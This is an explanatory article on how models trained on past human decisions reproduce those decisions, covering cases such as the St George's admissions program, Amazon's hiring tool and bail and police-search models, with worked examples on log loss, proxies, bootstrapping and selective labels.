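# Learning from historical or hypothetical data: why a model trained on past decisions repeats them

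## What it means to train a model on past decisions

Supervised learning builds a computer model from examples. Each example pairs a description of a case with an answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its answers come close to the recorded ones. If the answers are decisions that people made, such as whom to admit to a university or whom to release on bail, the model learns to predict what those people would have decided. Organisations build such models to save labour, or because they hope a computer will be more consistent than people. The models also reproduce the habits and errors in the past decisions, and can keep doing so after circumstances have changed.

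One well-documented case is an admissions program developed in the 1970s at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, wanted to automate the first reading of application forms. This stage mattered because the school rejected about three quarters of its applicants there and made offers to roughly 70% of those it interviewed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues screened candidates and wrote a program to mimic them, hoping also to remove inconsistencies between assessors. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that by 1979, after modifications, the program's results correlated 90-95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

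The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across an administrator using the program and asked him to change two entries on one applicant's file. Collier (2020) recalls in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* that the applicant scored 19 as a Caucasian man, low enough for an interview, and 37 as a non-Caucasian woman, high enough to be rejected. The 18-point gap equals the sum of two penalties reported by IEEE Spectrum, 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

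Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It estimated that the school might be refusing interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister confirmed that the school accepted the findings, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament.

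People wrote this program's rules by hand, compared its results with the panel's gradings and adjusted the rules until the two agreed. Supervised learning automates this fitting. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online book on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes software that applies an institution's written rules from software that replicates people's informal judgments, and treats the second as a job for machine learning. Franglen replicated the panel's judgments without machine learning, which makes the steps unusually easy to see.

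### The same fitting, done by an algorithm

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin later used a training algorithm for a similar job. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a model that estimated how likely the department's committee was to admit each applicant to its PhD program. A person still looked at every file, but the committee used the estimates to decide which files needed a full review. Texas Standard reported that the department adopted the system in 2013 and dropped it in early 2020.

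Features are the recorded facts a model receives about a case. GRADE's features were 427 numbers per applicant, derived from test scores, grades, previous universities, research interests and letters of recommendation. The label is what the model learns to predict, which for GRADE was whether the committee had admitted or rejected the applicant. GRADE multiplied each feature by a weight, added the products to get a total *s*, and converted *s* into a probability of admission, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

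Training chooses the model's weights using a loss, which measures how wrong the model is. GRADE used log loss, the usual choice: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. If the committee admitted an applicant, the loss is about 0.11 if the model had put the chance of admission at 90%, and about 2.30 if it had put it at 10%. The algorithm looked for the weights that minimised the total loss over all past applicants plus a penalty for large weights, which discouraged the model from using features of little value. Only 58 of the 427 features ended up with nonzero weights. Minimising log loss pushes each predicted probability towards the rate at which the committee admitted similar files, and the calculation does not include how students later fared in the program.

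Some of GRADE's features summarized earlier decisions. One was the log odds of the committee admitting previous applicants from the same university. Waters and Miikkulainen found such features very useful because the software, unlike the professors, had no other information about how good a university was. They also list what the features left out, including publications, fellowships and who wrote the letters. Such facts, which the human decision-maker saw but the data lack, are unrecorded information.

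A model can fit its training examples closely by learning coincidences in them, so developers test it on held-out cases, which played no part in training. Keir, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening*, did this with 22,258 applications to a medical school in New York State. Their task was nearly the same as Franglen's. Each application had 20 features and a label recording whether the school had invited the applicant to interview. They trained the model on 13,354 applications, used 4,452 to adjust its settings and tested it on the remaining 4,452. The model agreed with the school's decision on 95% of the training cases and 88% of the test cases.

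All of these applications came from the same five years at the same school. The training distribution is the population that training cases come from, and in this study it was narrower than "people who apply to medical school". It left out 5,555 applicants who had no interview decision, often because they had withdrawn. The 88% is a fair estimate of how the model would do on more applicants like those it was trained on, but only a guess at how it would do at another school, or at the same school ten years later.

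### What a high test score measures

The model's 88% agreement with the school should be compared with the score of a program that rejected everybody, which would have been about 83%. The school had invited 63% of the test applicants whom the model would have invited, and the model picked out 74% of those the school had invited. Together with the 88%, these figures imply that the school invited about 17% of the test applicants.

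Committees' inconsistency also limits how accurately a model can predict their decisions. Keir and colleagues plotted one year's invitations against evaluators' total scores and found a range in which the school invited about half of the applicants and rejected the other half. No model could predict all of those decisions from the scores alone, and the researchers did not want theirs to, because it would be fitting the quirks of individual screeners.

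Sources disagree about what the 90-95% figure for St George's measures. IEEE Spectrum describes it as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed, but Lowry and Macpherson call it a correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A program that gave every applicant ten points more than the panel did would still correlate perfectly with the panel. If the figure is a rate of agreement about whom to interview, it should be compared with 75%, the rate a program would get by rejecting every applicant.

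Either way, the program was built from the panel's gradings and judged against them. Suppose the panel marked a woman down because of her surname. The program would be counted as correct if it marked her down too, and wrong if it scored her on her exam results alone. Raising the program's agreement with the panel to 100% would have removed none of the panel's discrimination.

Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program introduced no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". This is probably right, and Franglen told an internal review that the rules on names and birthplaces came from data on earlier admissions. But the correlation alone does not establish it. Applicants with non-European names were presumably a minority, and a program could treat them more harshly than the panel had and still correlate well with the panel overall. Settling the point would require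 comparing the two sets of scores within that group.

Exam designers distinguish reliability, whether repeating a test gives the same result, from validity, whether the result measures what it is supposed to (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026, *The black box of AI assessment*). Markers of a ten-word spelling test will nearly always agree on the score, but the score is little guide to how well the pupil writes. Similarly, agreement between a model and a committee is evidence of something like reliability, but not evidence that the committee was choosing the right people.

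Keir and colleagues say medical schools have no gold standard, since no particular mix of qualities makes an ideal doctor. Developers can use a later outcome as the label, as *Evaluating the Influence of MCAT Scores on Medical Student Selection and Performance* (Cherfane, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) did with performance at medical school, though outcomes bring difficulties of their own. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37% of non-Caucasian students at St George's had entered through clearing, the scheme that fills leftover places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. This suggests that the screening was passing over people who went on to get the grades, although the percentages do not show how many of those students the program itself had rejected. Late entry also helped to hide the problem. About 12% of the school's students had non-European names,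 against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, so nobody looking at the student body would have suspected the screening.

### Real cases and invented ones

All the data discussed so far are historical, meaning they record decisions people made in real cases and sometimes what happened afterward. Hypothetical data consist of decisions made in invented cases or written for them. They come from wargames, surveys, simulations and synthetic text.

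Data is hypothetical if the cases are invented, even when the people deciding them are real. *Beyond unconscious bias* (Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel, 2025) describes an experiment from about thirty years ago in which Esmail and Everington applied for junior hospital posts with made-up CVs. They sent equivalent CVs in pairs, one under an Asian name and one under an English name. The hospital shortlisted neither candidate for 11 of the 23 posts, both for six, only the candidate with the English name for six, and only the candidate with the Asian name for none.

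An archive of real applications could hardly have shown this as clearly, because real applicants with different names also differ in other ways. Collier's two changes on the administrator's screen worked for the same reason. But an invented applicant never does the job, so there is no outcome to check the decision against, and the file contains only what its author thought to include.

It also matters whether the people deciding know that the case is invented. The hospitals did not know, but applicants who sit CASPer, a test the New York school had begun to use, do. They read or watch a scenario and answer three questions about it, and raters score their answers. A model trained on these answers would learn to predict what people write in a test when a place at medical school depends on it, which may differ from what they do on a ward.

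### When new cases differ from old ones

Whichever kind of data a model learns from, its users will apply the model to later cases. Any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of those cases is called a distribution shift. One kind is covariate shift, in which the frequency of different case features *x* changes but the right answer *y* for each *x* stays the same. Another is concept shift, in which the right *y* for the same *x* changes.

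The New York school could also face covariate shift. In the 2020–21 admissions cycle, 36 of its 6,092 applicants were Native American. Suppose it starts a recruitment drive, several hundred Native Americans apply the next year, and the committee keeps the same criteria. The right decision on any given file hasn't changed, but files that used to be rare are now common, and the model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it handles them. The model already rejected Native American applicants at a higher rate than the pool as a whole, and Keir and colleagues recommended that a person review every Native American applicant's file. They attributed the higher rejection rate to the small number of examples, though a low invitation rate in the school's past decisions could also have caused it.

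From fall 2022, the University of Michigan stopped using the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants, in any admission decision (Kim et al., 2025). This was a concept shift, because a committee that could once prefer the higher scorer of two otherwise identical PhD applicants now had to treat them the same. A model trained on the earlier decisions would still rank the higher scorer first if GRE scores had influenced those decisions. In some departments, the scores had a strong influence. *Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions approaches* (2021) uses machine learning to model seven years of admissions in one physics department. In the first four years, before the department adopted a scoring rubric, faculty focused on physics GRE scores and grade point averages.

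Covariate shift is easier to catch than concept shift, because a school can compare this year's files with the training files before anyone has made a decision. Under concept shift, the files may look the same as before, so noticing it takes either fresh human decisions or someone who knows that the rule has changed. Once the program did all the screening at St George's, the panel presumably stopped grading applications at that stage, and the school could not repeat the 1979 comparison without having assessors go back to grading forms.

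Whether a model matches past decisions, whether those decisions were good, and whether they suit the current case are separate questions. Testing the model on held-out files shows how well it matches, and St George's had a rough version of that answer in 1979. Judging the decisions themselves takes a standard from outside the record, such as the discrimination law that the Commission applied. Whether they suit a new case depends on what has changed since, which the old files cannot show. For example, a Michigan committee might have chosen well by the standards of 2019, and a model might copy its choices faithfully, but in 2023 that model would still be applying a rule that the university had abolished.

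## How training turns past decisions into a rule

Committees often decide the same kind of case in different ways, as the New York medical school did with borderline applicants. A model trained on such records has to make one prediction for similar cases that were decided differently, and log loss determines that prediction.

Suppose an archive contains 100 files with identical features, and the committee refused 80 of them and accepted 20. The model receives the same input each time, so it has to give the same output, a single probability of refusal *p*. Each refused file adds −ln *p* to the loss and each accepted file adds −ln(1 − *p*). The average loss over the 100 files is

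L(*p*) = −0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve is −0.8/*p* + 0.2/(1 − *p*), which equals zero at *p* = 0.8. It is negative below that point and positive above it, so 0.8 gives the lowest loss. The average loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that puts the chance of refusal at 50% and 0.93 for one that puts it at 99%. The 99% model does better on the 80 refusals, but its loss on each of the 20 acceptances is about 4.6.

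By the same calculation, if the committee refused a fraction *q* of the files, the loss is lowest at *p* = *q*. With more than two options, it is lowest when the probability of each option equals the share of decision-makers who chose it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when several experts each decide an equal share of the cases, the best prediction is the plain average of the experts' probabilities of choosing each option.

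Real archives rarely contain 100 identical files. With 427 features per applicant, as in the Texas admissions model, almost every file is unique, so the model has to pool similar files. The form of the model determines which files count as similar. A weighted sum like the Texas model's gives two very different applicants the same probability if their totals match. Penalties on large weights also pull predictions away from the exact shares. The derivation therefore gives the target that training approaches when the data are plentiful and the model is flexible enough, and real models approximate it.

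An 80:20 split can arise in several ways. Every member of the committee might refuse such files four times in five, depending on the day. Four members might always refuse them and a fifth always accept them. Or the committee might have been consistent, but 20 of the files came with an impressive letter that nobody entered in the data. Training produces a refusal probability of 0.8 in each case, because the loss depends only on the features and the labels.

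### From a probability to a decision

Someone still has to turn the 0.8 into decisions. One way is to sample, refusing each new file of this kind with probability 0.8. On average this keeps the 80:20 split, but not the reasons behind it. If the committee accepted 20 applicants because of their letters, and 20 of next year's 100 similar applicants have such letters, sampling will accept about four of those 20 and 16 of the other 80.

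The other common method is to always choose the likelier option, which means refusing all 100. On a test of agreement with the committee, this matches 80 of the 100 past decisions, while sampling matches 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A developer who chooses the method with the better test score will therefore choose the one that always refuses, even though the committee refused only 80 of the 100.

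A model that always picks the likelier decision can also widen a gap between groups. Suppose a committee refused 55% of applicants from one group and 45% of equally qualified applicants from another. A model that has learned these rates and refuses whenever the probability of refusal exceeds one half will refuse everybody in the first group and nobody in the second, which widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 100. The increase is usually much smaller in practice because real applicants differ in many other ways. The Texas committee avoided this particular problem by leaving the decisions to people.

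### Features that stand in for others

An organisation that knows its past decisions were biased may try deleting the sensitive feature before training. This removes the difference in predictions between groups if the files are otherwise identical. Suppose the 100 files came from 50 women and 50 men, and the committee refused 45 of the women and 35 of the men. A model that receives each applicant's sex will predict refusal with probability 0.9 for women and 0.7 for men. Without that feature, it will predict 0.8 for everyone.

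Suppose the files also record whether the applicant's CV contains a certain word, which appears on 38 of the women's CVs and two of the men's. The committee never noticed the word. Women submitted 95% of the 40 files that contain it, so the expected refusal rate for those files is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.89. For the other 60 files it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. These predictions minimise log loss, and they bring back most of the gap. In general, the prediction for a file is the average of the groups' refusal rates, weighted by the probability that the applicant belongs to each group given everything else in the file. Deleting the applicant's sex therefore achieves less when the remaining features reveal more about it.

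Amazon had this problem with an experimental hiring tool. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters, citing five people familiar with the project, that a team had been building the tool since 2014 and that it scored applicants from one to five stars. It was trained on CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). In 2015 the tool turned out not to be scoring men and women alike for software jobs and other technical posts. According to details from Reuters quoted on the blog Super Punch (2018), it marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

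Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms as neutral. This removed two stand-ins for the applicant's sex, but a verb like "executed" is harder to deal with because it describes the applicant's work as well as being a clue to their sex, and a CV contains hundreds of such words. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out the same discrimination arising in other ways. Poor performance may have been another reason, since Arab News (2018) reports that the technology was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down.

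A shortage of women in the data would not by itself have produced the penalty, though people often give it as the reason. If Amazon had hired women and men with similar CVs at the same rate, the best prediction for a CV with the word "women's" would have been no lower than for a similar CV without it, though less reliable because there were few examples. Either the past decisions had favoured men, or the label was something else, such as resemblance to the CVs of existing staff. Recruiter's description of models trained on patterns in old CVs fits both explanations.

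### What a model of judges picks up

A photograph contains far more potential stand-ins than a CV. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) used police photographs to study judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide shortly after an arrest whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested. The data cover arrests from January 2017 to January 2020. The researchers trained their models on 22,696 cases and took their main results from another 9,604, in which the judges had jailed 23.3% of defendants. They set aside another 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the article, then repeated the analysis on them and got similar results.

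Ludwig and Mullainathan trained two models to predict whether a judge would jail or release a defendant. One received the charge and the defendant's criminal record, age and sex, and the other received only the pixels of the defendant's photograph. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailed defendant gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing scores 0.5. The two models together scored 0.780 and the photograph model alone scored 0.625, so the photograph alone achieved about 45% of the combined improvement over guessing. Measured by the share of variation explained, the photograph accounted for about 27% of what the models could predict.

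Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of photograph scores 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences was only 4.8 points.

The photograph model was not given the defendants' sex or skin colour, but its predictions of detention were about 12 points higher for men than for women and, after adjusting for sex, age and race, 4.4 points higher for the darkest skin than for the lightest. These traits, together with others that psychologists knew to affect people's reactions to faces, explained only 22% of the variation in the model's predictions. To find out what else it was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that differed in predicted detention and asked people to describe the difference. Two descriptions came up repeatedly, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced".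 Judges had jailed the least well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 points more often than the best-groomed quarter, and the least heavy-faced quarter 7 points more often than the heaviest-faced. Public defenders and legal aid staff had not known about either pattern.

Judges might have responded to defendants' faces because faces indicate risk, so Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether risk could fully explain the response. If it did, differences in the photograph score would have to correspond to differences in rearrest nearly twice as large as those in the data. The data cover rearrests only among released defendants, but to close the gap, the relationship between the score and rearrest would have to be almost five times as strong among jailed defendants. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors.

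The evidence that defendants' faces influenced the judges is tentative because the judges had information that the data did not record. They could read the police account of the arrest and hear from lawyers and sometimes relatives, and an unkempt appearance may be correlated with what they learned. The researchers also ran an experiment in which members of the public saw criminal records and randomly altered photographs in hypothetical cases, then decided whom to jail. Participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced versions. Because the alterations were random, the faces themselves must have made the difference, but the participants were not judges and their decisions had no real consequences.

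If a court trained a model on these decisions and included the photographs, the model would recommend jail for some people partly because they looked dishevelled. Without the photographs, it would make the same prediction for tidy and dishevelled defendants with the same record, unless another feature stood in for appearance.

A model also averages over influences that no file contains. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite studies linking judges' decisions to the weather, to whether the judge's football team had lost, and to whether the hearing fell on the defendant's birthday. Without these features, the model's prediction for a given file is the same in any weather. Kleinberg and colleagues also modelled judges' decisions, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, and concluded that judges tend to respond to noise as if it were signal. A model that drops some of this noise might decide better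 than the judges it copies.

### When a copy does better than the person copied

Psychologists had evidence by 1970 that a model trained only to imitate people can outperform them. They use the word bootstrapping to mean fitting a linear formula to an expert's judgments and then using the formula in place of the expert. The word has an unrelated meaning in statistics.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how psychotic 861 psychiatric patients were, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic, only afterwards, to compare the psychologists with their formulas. Of the 29 formulas, 25 (86%) were more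 accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. Even when he fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formula was more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

| Correlation with the actual diagnosis | Ratings | Formula fitted to the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 | 0.33 |
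| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Goldberg explained the result with an equation for a judge's accuracy, *r*:

*r* = *G* · *Rₑ* · *Rₛ* + *C* · √(1 − *Rₑ*²) · √(1 − *Rₛ*²).

*Rₑ* is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the truth, and *G* is how closely the judge's own weighted sum agrees with that best one. *Rₛ* is how consistently the judge follows their own weighted sum, and *C* measures whether their departures from it tend to be in the right direction. A formula that applies the judge's weighted sum every time has an accuracy of *G* · *Rₑ*. Replacing the judge with this formula recovers the accuracy lost to inconsistency but gives up any accuracy the departures added. On Goldberg's averages, the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, which leaves a small net gain.

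The same issue applies to the committee's 20 acceptances. A model that ignores them improves on the committee if they came from moods, but loses useful information if they came from letters that only the committee saw.

Bootstrapping does not improve *G*. If a judge puts too much weight on one scale, the formula does the same for every patient. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser, two experts on psychological testing, that misconceptions common to all the judges would pass into the model. In an extreme example, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated how severe each case was overall. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that these ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, although the individual details the doctors noted did predict survival when a researcher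 fitted weights to the survival times. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give figures for the same study in which a formula copying the ratings was no better than the ratings. The doctors' observations helped predict survival only when the formula was trained on the outcome, which is the subject of the next section.

In later reviews, the gain is common but modest. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average correlation with the truth was 0.55, and their formulas' was 0.64. The second figure may be slightly too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from the equation above, and they point out that a proper test needs new cases. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's review, which left out studies where judges received feedback, formulas did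 better on 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero.

Organisations usually want to copy experts, so the smaller figure matters more here. In one study of bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies, the officers at first did slightly better than the formulas copying them. According to Dawes, the officers classified 74% of firms correctly and the formulas 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some very lopsided financial ratios and refitted the formulas, and 72% of the formulas beat the officers they were copying. Whether a formula beats the person it copies can evidently depend on how its builder prepares the features.

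Much of a copy's gain over the expert seems to come from applying any sensible formula the same way each time, rather than from the expert's hidden wisdom. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that even linear formulas with random weights did better than real judges, as long as someone had first coded each feature so that it related to the outcome in a consistent direction. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found that random weights applied consistently to every applicant also beat expert judgments in three hiring datasets covering 847 people.

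### What a majority removes and what it keeps

Averaging people's judgments is another way to remove inconsistency. In Goldberg's data, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings was more accurate than a formula that copied a typical psychologist. Fitting a formula to the average brought no further improvement, because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that at least three are right is

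10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The majority is right 83.7% of the time, well above the rate for any single judge. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

Real judges tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose each of the five is right 90% of the time on six cases in ten and 40% of the time on the other four. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right on 99.1% of the easier cases and 31.7% of the harder ones. That is 72.2% in total, so voting loses most of its benefit.

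A model that always picks the more likely decision in effect follows the majority of the people whose decisions it was trained on. If it were trained on thousands of judges like these, with features that distinguish the easier cases from the harder ones, it would get all the easier cases right and all the harder ones wrong. Its accuracy would be 60%, lower than any single judge's. Likewise, if all 100 applicants in the 80:20 example deserved a place, the committee was wrong about 80 of them, and a model that copies its majority decision is wrong about all 100.

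Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can outperform the experts it learned from. Software that picks moves or words from predicted probabilities usually has a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it samples from those probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likeliest option, and near zero the software almost always picks that option. Zhang and colleagues proved that if all the experts face the same mix of cases, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. The objection that a copy cannot beat its source is therefore correct at that temperature, and any improvement has to come from lowering it.

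Researchers trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. The records gave only the moves and the result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a level of roughly 1500, above every player in their training data. The 1500 model did not outperform the players in its training data.

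The researchers used Stockfish to evaluate the 1000 model's moves and see where the improvement came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but raised it by more than five percentage points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and then blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, no single blunder is likely to be the most common choice.

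Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model's result arose because a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The stronger players' remaining errors are ones they share. Consistent with this, players in the 1500 dataset varied less in their choice of move than those in the other two. This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on three models, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. They also say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Chess programs trained by reward for winning games had already far surpassed human experts.

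Experts can differ in their strengths as well as in their mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass the experts it learns from. In skill denoising, the experts' errors cancel out, as in the chess models. In skill selection, the model follows each expert where that expert is strong. In skill generalization, it combines what different experts know. The researchers studied these using hypothetical data written by simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity among the experts helped the model surpass them.

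Skill selection doesn't require information about which expert is the specialist. Suppose three experts answer questions that each have ten possible answers, and on each question one expert knows the answer while the other two guess at random. The right answer then has an average probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4, and each wrong answer has about 0.07. A model trained on the experts' answers that always gives the most probable one is right every time. But if the other two experts learned the same mistake from the same textbook, their wrong answer has a probability of two thirds, and the model gives that answer every time.

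## Predicting the decision or predicting the outcome

An organisation that distrusts its past decisions can instead train a model on outcomes, such as the survival times used in the Hodgkin's disease study. A court could train a model on whether defendants came back for trial, and a medical school could train one on how well its students did. Decisions influenced by a judge's dislike of unkempt defendants would then no longer be used as the right answers.

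However, past decisions still determine which outcomes are known. A court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial if released, and St George's never learned how its rejected applicants would have done there. Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for cases where the decision-maker took a certain action. A model trained on them can err in a direction few people would expect.

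### A model of police searches

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) examines the common belief that a model trained on biased decisions must share the bias. Its main example is a police officer deciding whether to search a pedestrian for contraband. The data include the pedestrian's race and other features, such as age and the location of the stop. The officer also has information that isn't in the data, such as how the pedestrian behaved, and uses all of it to estimate the probability that the pedestrian is carrying contraband.

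An officer gains 1 from finding contraband and loses *c* on every search, so an unbiased officer searches anyone whose probability of carrying contraband is at least *c*. A biased officer gains an extra τ from searching a Black pedestrian, so they search Black pedestrians whose probability is at least *c* − τ. The data show whether someone had contraband only if an officer searched them.

A developer could train a model on these data in three ways. The model could predict whether officers searched a person, using data on everyone the police stopped. It could predict whether a person had contraband, using data on only the people officers searched. Or it could predict, for everyone stopped, whether officers searched the person and found contraband, but this would treat everyone they did not search as if they had no contraband.

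Suppose a group of Black pedestrians all have the same recorded features. One fifth of them carry contraband with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.1, and officers can tell the two kinds apart by their behaviour. The group's true contraband rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. Unbiased officers with a search threshold of 0.3 search only the riskier fifth, while biased officers, whose threshold for Black pedestrians is below 0.1, search the whole group.

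| What the model predicts | Unbiased officers | Biased officers |
|---|---|---|
| An officer searches the person | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| The person has contraband (trained on searches only) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| An officer searches the person and finds contraband | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The predicted decision and the compound label both rise when officers are biased, so models trained on them inherit the bias. The predicted outcome falls from 0.60 to 0.20. Rambachan and Roth call this fall bias reversal. They proved that in general, as τ grows in their model, predictions for Black pedestrians rise or stay the same under the decision and compound labels, and fall or stay the same under the outcome label. Predictions for white pedestrians do not change.

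The reversal happens because unbiased officers pick out suspicious people using information the model doesn't have. The model learns a 60% success rate from those searches and applies it to everyone with the same file. When officers search everyone, no such selection distorts the rate.

A model that favours a group can still be wrong. Suppose white pedestrians with the same features as the Black pedestrians carry contraband at the same rates, but officers search the white pedestrians only above the 0.3 threshold. The outcome model will predict 0.60 for white pedestrians and 0.20 for Black pedestrians, although the true rate is 0.20 for both. If the police searched everyone above 0.3, they would search all the white pedestrians in this group and none of the Black ones. The compound label gives 0.12 for white pedestrians and 0.20 for Black pedestrians, so with a cutoff of 0.15 the police would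 search only the Black pedestrians. Both models are wrong only about white pedestrians. Rambachan and Roth's claim is about how a model's predictions change as the officers become more biased, and they take no position on whether any particular model is fair.

In hiring, admissions and lending, a biased decision-maker selects fewer people from the disfavoured group, so fewer of their outcomes are recorded instead of more, but the reversal still occurs. Suppose half the Black applicants with a certain CV would succeed in a job with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.5, and a manager can tell them apart at interview. An unbiased manager hires them all, and a model trained on their performance correctly predicts 0.65. A biased manager hires only the better half, and the model predicts 0.8 for every Black applicant with that CV. The manager's bias makes the model less accurate as well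 as more favourable to Black applicants. Conversely, if a college lowers its bar for a group through affirmative action, a model trained on its students' results will predict worse results for that group than it would have otherwise.

### What the reversal depends on

Rambachan and Roth's result needs several things to be true.

- The developer trains only on people whom officers searched, and does not correct for how the officers chose them.
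- Officers have unrecorded information that helps predict who has contraband. Without it, they could not have told the riskier fifth from the rest, and the success rate would have been 0.20 whomever they searched.
- Officers use this information well enough to rank people by risk. Some random error is allowed, as long as it is unrelated to the outcome and to the unrecorded information and follows a suitable distribution.
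- The bias takes the form of a lower threshold for one group. Officers might instead overestimate a group's risk because of a stereotype, or judge its members less accurately, and the result might then differ.
- The outcomes are accurate. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore it on white ones, the label itself is biased.
- The model receives race, or features that reveal it.

If the features only partly reveal race, the gap between the groups can move in either direction. Suppose nearly all white pedestrians and few Black pedestrians have a certain feature, and bias leads officers to search more of the Black pedestrians who have it. These searches lower the prediction for everyone with the feature, which benefits mostly white pedestrians.

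Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk program. From 2008 to 2013 the police made over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They used only the stops that led to a search, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded information. In half of these records they fitted a model of who had contraband. In the other half they pretended that the police had not searched people whose predicted risk fell below a threshold, using different thresholds for Black and white people to create different amounts of bias. They kept half the records as searches each time, and the Black share of those searches varied from 80% to 95%.

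They then trained a model on each of the three labels. As the artificial bias grew, the outcome model placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there. This is good evidence that the effect persists with real features and limited data. It provides little evidence about the actual officers, because the researchers created the bias themselves, in the form they assumed in their theory.

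### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with selective labels in a study of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers used failure to appear as their main label. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on the age, current charge and criminal record of released defendants, and tested it on other cases.

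The model gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges had released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and been reluctant to jail people.

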